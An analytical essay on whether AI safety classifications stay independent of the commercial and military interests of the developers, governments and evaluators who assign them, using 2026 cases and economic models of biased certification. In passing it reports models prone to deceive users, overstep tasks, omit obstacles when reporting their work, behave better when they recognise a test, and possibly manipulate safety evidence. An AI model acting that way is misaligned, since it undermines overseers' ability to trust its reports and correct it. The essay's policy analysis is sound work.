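# Independence of AI safety classifications from the commercial and military interests of those who assign them

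## What safety labels are and what independence means

A safety label is a judgement about an AI system that determines how people may use it. It may be a grade in a company's written policy, such as "High" or "Critical", or a yes-or-no decision on release. Most labels come from companies that sell the systems, armed forces that buy them or governments that compete over them, all of which have something to gain or lose by the label. The labeller is the person or body that decides the label, and its stake is whatever it gains or loses through that label.

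In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, while the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before its rival Anthropic went public.

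OpenAI made both decisions itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development, which an internal advisory group may examine and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee. Jackson credits the company with holding the model back but objects that a private company should not make that decision.

OpenAI gave the successor serious grades too, rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi quotes these grades in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI could still sell the model because its rules require stronger safeguards for a high grade but do not automatically forbid release. It made GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, available to all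 ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and kept it from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

So GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of a judgment about its conduct, while GPT-6.2 Astra was graded on ability. Outsiders have little information about conduct. OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra partly for how it reported its work to users. In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI wrote that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting. Those two statements don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

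### From test to label

No instrument measures safety directly. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the science too young to certify any system as "safe". A few months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) still found no rigorous science of AI evaluation. Developers and outside evaluators told the American broadcaster NPR much the same in September 2026, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A safety label rests on test results, a guess about what the tests missed, a threshold, and a decision about how much remaining risk to accept. Commercial or military interests can influence each of these, as well as publication.

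A labeller's interests can first affect a label through the choice of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute starts from a pathway to harm, such as an inexperienced attacker seeking help with a cyberattack, and builds tasks that imitate it. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not imply a low score in another. A labeller who wants a model to be classed as safe can therefore test it where it is weak, and one who wants it classed as dangerous can pick a task that sounds more dangerous than it is. Testing a wider range of behaviour helps guard against this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers attempts to bypass safeguards, deception of users, obedience to restrictions and evasion of monitoring. It includes work by the institute and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but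 OpenAI compiled the card.

Test results also depend on how much effort evaluators make. A model rarely shows all it can do at the first attempt, so evaluators try different instructions, extra training, software tools and ways round the safeguards, a process they call elicitation. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute also warns that evaluators can make a model look stronger than it is by tuning it on the same tasks that they later score. The institute's quickest automated round takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. Its deepest round, which uses expert attackers and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks for the testing alone.

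NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio ended up with four. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. This is good evidence that the developer controlled how much effort went into the evaluation, but weak evidence that OpenAI wanted a lower score, since a launch date would explain the hurry just as well.

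Interpreting test results leaves even more room for judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results about settings outside the test. Models may also recognise a test and behave better because of it, and OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The scores alone cannot show whether a clean result reflects safe behaviour or concealment, so a seller may find it reassuring while a critic distrusts it. One critic, thezvi, concluded that, without a change of course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always know they are being tested.

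Safety thresholds leave room for judgement. Under OpenAI's rules, as Help Net Security summarises them, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools and no human involved, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. The labeller decides how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as "hardened". The AI Security Institute wants to define in advance which test results would cross a threshold, which would stop anyone from moving the threshold after seeing the results, but it described this as a longer-term ambition. Even with a precise threshold, someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards around a model are good enough to release it.

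The last step is publication, where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Outside assessment does not fully remove this discretion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

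### Who the labellers are and what they stand to gain

Developers label their own models, and clearing a model lets them sell it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Developers also have reasons to err toward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond to such practices too. A "too dangerous to release" label can also advertise a product's power and support calls for rules that burden rivals. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to a company's own benefit.

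Anthropic's pause shows how hard it is to tell whether caution helps or hurts a company commercially. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock-market debut, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". The critical blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that the shares rose by about 7% that morning. It also notes that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement. The company's prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue. Caution may lose sales this quarter and still win trust, staff or investors later.

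A military buyer wants the capability, and a "deployable" label lets the buyer get it sooner. The buyer also suffers some of the harm from a wrong clearance, since its own personnel rely on the system. A buyer can also use an adverse label as leverage over a supplier, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" may be an example.

Government institutes sell nothing, but the states that run them have interests too. The AI Security Institute counts the absence of conflicts of interest among the chief merits of outside evaluators, though it is an outside evaluator itself. A state may want its home industry to flourish, a foreign competitor's models to look unsafe, or its ministers to avoid a scandal. An institute that tests models before release also needs the companies to give it access.

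Paid contractors want to be hired again, so they can be tempted to report findings that please the client. The consulting firm Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and it already had a separate business relationship with the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release. Contractors can also be tempted to report worrying findings if those bring in more work.

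Non-profit evaluators depend on developers in subtler ways. METR, one of the best known, says that it takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on the project in question have close personal relationships with company employees. An organisation that raises money to study dangerous AI also has a reason to conclude that AI is dangerous. Critics have interests too, though such interests do not make them or METR wrong. Ball, who grades AI companies every week, welcomed Amodei's concession as doing more for her argument than anything she had published this year.

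### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence means having no stake in the result and not being controlled by anyone who has one. Freedom from control matters as much as having no stake. Even with no stake in OpenAI's sales, SecureBio would still have had only four days for its work.

A first-party assessment is done by the developer, a second-party assessment by a contractor or customer of the developer, and a third-party assessment by a body with no such tie. Everyday usage is looser. For example, NPR calls Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic a third-party partnership, though it is second-party by these definitions. Brundage and colleagues set a demanding standard for third parties, which requires freedom from commercial and political influence, disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

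Independence in fact depends on what actually influences the labeller, while independence in appearance depends on what an informed outsider would believe influences it. A labeller can appear more or less independent than it is. METR's disclosures make it look less independent than an evaluator that has the same ties but doesn't disclose them, and a government institute with no commercial income may look independent while a ministry pressures it. Complete separation is also rare in so small a field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

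### Bias, error and risk tolerance

A safety label can be wrong by calling a dangerous system safe (a false clearance) or a safe system dangerous (a false alarm). Either can come from error, such as a badly built test or a grading mistake. Such errors wouldn't be expected to consistently favor anyone's interests. Bias here means a shift in the label caused by the labeller's stake in the result. It doesn't require dishonesty, because an evaluator may stop looking sooner when the results are welcome.

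Labellers can also disagree honestly. Suppose a labeller puts the probability that a system is dangerous at p, the harm from a false clearance at C and the harm from a false alarm at A. Withholding the system does less harm on average when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + C). Someone who thinks a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false alarm withholds the system when p is above 10%, while someone who thinks they are equally bad withholds it only above 50%. If both put the probability of danger at 20%, they will label the system differently on the same evidence, though neither is biased. They differ in risk tolerance, which they can debate openly.

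A biased labeller can underestimate p, by testing less or by reading doubtful results kindly, or it can count its own revenue as part of A without saying so. If the cautious labeller with the nine-to-one ratio includes lost sales, and this raises A from 1 to 4, the cut-off rises from 10% to about 31%, and a system with a 20% chance of being dangerous now goes on sale. If a labeller instead adds its fear of being blamed for a disaster to C, the cut-off falls.

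Nearly every labeller has a motive, so having one is not evidence of bias. Evidence would be that parties with different stakes label the same system differently, or that a labeller's verdicts change when its stake changes, for example when a competitor catches up or somebody else starts to pay. Either pattern counts as evidence only if the labels being compared were based on the same information, similar effort and the same threshold. The second is most convincing when an experimenter assigns the stake at random, because then little else can explain the change.

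A dispute from June 2026 fits the first pattern but fails the conditions. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers in response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. A company with sales to lose and a government with security and political aims thus reached opposite verdicts on the same model. But this is Anthropic's account,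 and the government's letter gave no specifics. Officials may have known more than the company or accepted less risk.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra lost OpenAI a launch, which is evidence against the view that revenue always takes priority. It does not establish that OpenAI judges its models without bias. The company was already under scrutiny for security incidents, including one in July that involved the AI platform Hugging Face, and another failure might have hurt it more than a seven-week delay.

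## How developers' written rules assign the labels

Several large AI companies publish a safety framework, a written policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous ability. Outsiders can learn from these policies who inside the company may call a model safe and who may change the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

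It is harder to tell which rules OpenAI now follows. When the company graded GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it still cited the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had announced a rewrite in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices. The April 2025 text therefore gives the formal procedure, but OpenAI may now follow practices that the text doesn't mention.

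### Who drafts, who decides and who finds out afterwards

Anthropic's procedure centres on the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to cover all its released models and some internal ones. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks outside experts it trusts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its public mission.

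The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that someone has broken it, which is a lot of power for one employee. Staff can take a complaint to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. They aren't independent, since they work for the company, but 200 people are more likely than two to notice if the report is misleading.

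Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic itself has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. Labeling a model "below threshold" therefore spares the company a compulsory review of that label. The trust can partly make up for this because it has been able to demand a review of any Risk Report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers.

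The conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic also says reviewers should not depend "entirely" on it and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, which still allows a reviewer to depend mostly on them. The timing rules are weaker, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer decide before the review is finished. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. A critical review can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but it usually comes too late to affect the current one. Anthropic wants the review to take place before the board's and says it may later require this.

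Outsiders also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedure, but not whether it reached the right answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the misalignment assessment. This is not an outside opinion, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment concerns models of the same family. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day manipulate the evidence used in such assessments.

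OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

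That committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the terms gave the committee power to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. Anthropic's policy gives no comparable power. But the Foundation also owns a large share of OpenAI, so the committee answers to a body that gains when the company's products sell. In November 2026, OpenAI used looser wording, saying that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

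| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Its own specialists, with outside testers "as appropriate" | Its own staff, with outside testers when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Who writes the recommendation? | The specialists who draft the Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
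| Who can overrule them? | No special procedure, but the board and the trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | The board |
| What does the board see? | The report, the internal feedback and the decision, after approval | Whatever its safety committee asks for |
| When must the company consult outsiders? | When a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or when the trust asks | No fixed trigger; the advisory group may seek independent opinions |

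The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was similar. A model that had reached a dangerous level of ability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had accepted the case for its safety, and Google named its own internal councils as examples. By the definition of independence used here, none of these companies gives the ordinary decision to an independent labeller.

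The written rules indicate who has the power to decide, but they reveal little about how those people use it. They don't record how often OpenAI's leaders have rejected the advisory group's advice, or whether Anthropic's chief executive has ever sent a report back. They also contain little about the people who do the testing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, a company can shrink or reorganise its testing staff without changing its written framework.

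### What a rival's release changes

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a system of High or Critical ability without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk" but might now release a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The revision split safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework voluntarily.

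OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards then achieve less. Under the conditions it set, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. If two companies both make that last promise, neither can use the other as an excuse to drop below the other's level of protection. But a third company that doesn't make the promise can still pull both of them down to just above its own level. OpenAI, which would gain from a quicker release, also judges for itself whether its conditions are met.

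Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, included a comparison with other models in the threshold itself. It classed a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched what others already offered would fall short of that level.

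These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one company's system adds to what other companies' systems already pose. Suppose attackers need only one poorly protected model. One such model on the market creates a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, and a second raises it to 5.5%. The company that releases the second can truthfully say that it adds half a percentage point. Once both are on sale, the first company can say the same, because withdrawing its model alone would cut the risk only from 5.5% to 5%. Each company is then held responsible for half a point, and neither is held responsible for the other 4.5 points.

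The argument's soundness depends on whether rivals would behave the same way whatever the company does. If they would, holding back costs the company a great deal and protects almost nobody. If they would follow its example, the effect of releasing is much larger than half a point. Anthropic's leaders have argued on both sides of this. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's responsible practices push others to match them. He may be right that rivals would copy cheap practices but not an expensive pause, but that needs evidence, and the company making the argument profits from the answer that lets it continue.

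Anthropic makes marginal arguments harder to use than ordinary ones. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The company must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of going ahead, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the industry's total risk. Outsiders can then at least see that the company is proceeding despite a danger it acknowledges.

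### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let it lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

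Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise on 24 February. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Its reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

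This is a serious argument, but it also suits a company that would lose revenue by pausing. Readers can't tell from the text whether the company was motivated by the argument or by the revenue.

Anthropic kept two promises to delay, which apply under opposite conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the usual case. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei as saying that leading American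 AI companies are often only a few months apart.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. The paper welcomes the new reports, though these still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

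Anthropic also remains free to stop when no rule requires it, as version 3.1 states. In late 2026, according to Mathur, the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic could still act cautiously without the pledge, but outsiders no longer had a standard for saying that a delay was due and had not happened.

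### Who can move the threshold

A company that writes its own thresholds can change a label without changing the model or the tests. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026.

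Some changes removed fixed requirements that might have constrained the company. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, because tests go out of date and can miss new dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute hopes to do the opposite and fix such tests beforehand. Anthropic's October revision also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The company explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but it loosened the rule just after missing the three-month deadline by three days. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

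The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress, with the prospect of still greater acceleration to come. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Progress has therefore doubled when a single year brings a gain of about 81 times. However, the normal rate is partly a guess about what would have happened without AI.

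In July 2026 Anthropic clarified this definition. It decided that if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, this would not cross the threshold, however much the tools had contributed, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. The clarification made the threshold harder to reach. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in the next month's Risk Report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. A suspicious reader could see this as a company adjusting a rule shortly before applying it.

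Anthropic's later disclosure counts against the simplest version of that suspicion. On 10 November, about four months after narrowing the definition, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold for the more serious label, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Not every amendment has favoured the company. An April 2026 amendment gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews. The July revision required Anthropic to disclose each redaction but reduced the number of staff entitled to the fully unredacted report.

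### Labels given as a precaution

The tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the label then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

The default label for an unresolved question changes what a developer gains from testing. If the default is "safe", a company that wants to sell can benefit from testing less thoroughly, whereas if it is "dangerous", the company has to do enough work to earn the "safe" label. But the company still judges whether its own work is convincing.

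In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It kept the lighter label but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one the heavier label would have required.

In version 3.4, the burden of proof varies with the danger. For AI systems that might sabotage high-stakes work, a plausible danger is enough. For automated research, Anthropic must determine that the threshold has been met, though it may rely on expectation as well as observation. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already over, so a label based only on past results would come too late. However, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't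 seen, and Anthropic did not specify in its filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

OpenAI has also acted before it was sure of a grade. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the company warned in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then confirmed the grade on 1 September after more tests.

A precautionary label can work against a company's commercial interest because the company bears the costs immediately, while the danger may turn out not to exist. The company may have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or pay for more monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company that cared only about sales would avoid such a label when the tests were inconclusive, so assigning one is evidence that the company has other concerns. But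 once a company has built the safeguards for one Critical model, it can give the next one the same grade and sell it under the same protection for much less.

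## What theory predicts when an interested party assigns the label

Suppose a labeller must decide whether to release a system. Let p be the probability that the system causes serious harm, H the size of that harm, B what the labeller gains from release, and s the share of the harm that the labeller bears. A labeller that considers only its own gains and losses releases the system when p × s × H is less than B, or p < B / (s × H).

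Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is H = 1,000 and the gain from release is B = 10. A labeller that bears all the harm (s = 1) clears any system with less than a 1% chance of causing it, while one that bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1) clears any system below 10%. If both agree that a system has a 4% chance of causing the harm, the first expects to lose 40 and withholds it, while the second expects to lose 4 and releases it. They assign opposite labels even though they have the same evidence, report it honestly and agree on how bad the harm would be.

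A military need raises B. Suppose a force's own personnel would suffer half the harm (s = 0.5). The cut-off is then 2% when B is 10. If a war raises B to 30, the cut-off rises to 6% and the 4% system goes into service. A capability that saves lives benefits the public too, and a neutral labeller would also count that benefit, so the higher cut-off isn't necessarily bias. It is bias if B includes an officer's promotion or a programme's budget, or if the labeller ignores harm to civilians.

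The same rule can produce false alarms. Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to the public, but the official who approves it gains only 1 and, through blame, would lose as much as the public in any disaster. The official's cut-off is then 0.1%, compared with 1% for the public.

### Choosing a test that persuades

Suppose a regulator assigns the label but an interested party chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the interested party can still make its preferred label more likely through its choice of test, even if the regulator is perfectly rational and knows how the test was chosen.

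Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, but he must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows the design. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

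A critic or a rival who wants a system to be labelled dangerous is in the prosecutor's position. A developer wants the opposite label and can use the same method. A regulator that considers a false clearance nine times as bad as a false alarm will clear a system only if the chance of danger is at most 10%. If 20 of every 100 systems are dangerous, it clears none without a test. A perfect test would let it clear the 80 safe ones. The developer's best test passes all 80 plus four-ninths of the dangerous ones, about 9 more. One in ten of the systems that pass is dangerous, so the regulator clears all 89. By the regulator's own weighting, these false clearances are as bad as the 80 false alarms it would have made by refusing every system, so the whole benefit of the test goes to the developer.

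The developer's test still fails about 11 systems, all of them dangerous. So a developer can be right about every system it holds back and still be biased in what it clears. Candour can even help sales. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a car salesman tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes the others more willing to buy.

These results require strong assumptions, namely that the interested party can choose any pattern of errors, shares the regulator's starting beliefs and can't hide a result. Real developers have less control over their tests' errors but more control over what they publish. The prosecutor must also be able to commit to the investigation in advance. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), such a commitment is valuable exactly when the best test includes some randomness, as the prosecutor's does. Developers may therefore not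 solve the problem by committing to their tests and thresholds in advance, because committing to a slanted test makes its results more persuasive.

Caution does not fully protect the regulator either. Robertson studies a judge who minds a wrongful conviction much more than she values a just verdict, and finds that the prosecutor still gains from designing the investigation, as long as he doesn't underestimate how much she minds one.

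Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a case in which slanting doesn't help. A lobbyist funds a study for a politician who chooses a policy on a sliding scale. The lobbyist does best with a fully revealing study if its preferred policy depends mainly on the facts, and with no study at all if that policy is mainly a fixed position. A slanted study never does better than the better of these two options. The politician adjusts the policy gradually as evidence comes in, whereas the judge switches from acquittal to conviction at a single point. Safety labels with sharp thresholds are more like the judge's decision, so they give an interested party more reason to slant the test.

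### What a rater for hire reveals

A developer may instead pay an outside rater, which has its own interest. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A single certifier can learn the quality and choose what to tell buyers. In a range of such markets, it earns most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Buyers assume the worst about a product without a certificate, so sellers pay for one even though it reveals very little.

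Lizzeri takes quality as given, but AI developers decide how much to spend on safety. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when producers choose quality, a certificate must reveal something to give them a reason to improve it. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that a monopoly certifier then sends noisy signals, and that how much it discloses affects the quality producers choose. An uninformative safety label could therefore lead developers to build less safe systems.

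Missing results are also hard to interpret. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) analyses a market in which the certifier's most profitable design leaves some sellers informed about their goods and others uninformed. A seller with a bad result can then withhold it and be mistaken for one that never had a test.

*Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers that award pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A certifier with no interest in profit might do the same to attract companies that would avoid a precise score, so a vague grade does not prove that the rater is driven by profit. How the rater earns its money is more informative. *Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022) finds that a rater paid by the seller can give perfectly precise ratings if the payments are public. If the payments are secret,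 sellers tend to pay extra for high ratings, and the ratings become coarser.

### Shopping for a favourable rater

A company can get a false clearance from honest raters if it consults enough of them. Suppose five raters each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The company can then publish that verdict and withhold the others. Someone who wants a safe system labelled dangerous can use the same method. A developer can also use it without outside raters, by trying five versions of its own test.

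If the raters use similar tests, their errors will overlap, and shopping among them for a favorable verdict will help less. Publishing every verdict is a stronger check on shopping, because if five independent raters each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the system, the chance that all five do so is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

The economists Skreta and Veldkamp formally modelled ratings shopping in 2009. According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), raters in their model report truthfully but some investors are naive, and noisier information gives sellers more opportunity to shop for a favourable rating. AI evaluation is noisy enough for this to be a concern.

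In Bolton and colleagues' model, raters can also lie. A rating agency gets an imperfect signal about whether a bond is good or bad. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to publish it, and pays only if it does. Some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If a bond defaults, investors can tell whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

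A credit rating agency with evidence that a bond is bad inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the future profits it expects to lose through damage to its reputation. That expected loss is the chance that the evidence is right, times the chance that a bad bond defaults, times the future profits at stake. If the evidence is 90% reliable, bad bonds default 20% of the time and future profits are 100, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18, so the agency inflates the rating for any fee above 18. It does so more readily when more investors trust its ratings, when defaults are rarer and when the client brings repeat business.

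Competition between raters may not help. Bolton and colleagues find that, over a broad range of conditions, two agencies produce a less efficient market than one, because issuers can publish whichever rating is better. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but he assumes that certifiers keep to the disclosure rules they choose and that buyers aren't naive. More AI evaluators would therefore do most good if developers couldn't suppress their findings. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying an agency in advance, whatever its rating, removes its motive to inflate, but only compulsory publication stops issuers from shopping for the better rating. An agency with a guaranteed fee may also do careless work, so Bolton and colleagues recommend oversight of its methods too.

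### Reputation and liability

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a formal model to test rating agencies' long-standing argument that fear of losing investors' trust keeps them honest. They found that the argument holds only if an agency earns enough from sources other than rating complex products. If most of its income comes from complex products, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. By this reasoning, an evaluator whose income comes entirely from AI developers is more likely to be too lenient than one with many other clients. A consultancy's other income offers less protection if it comes from the same developers.

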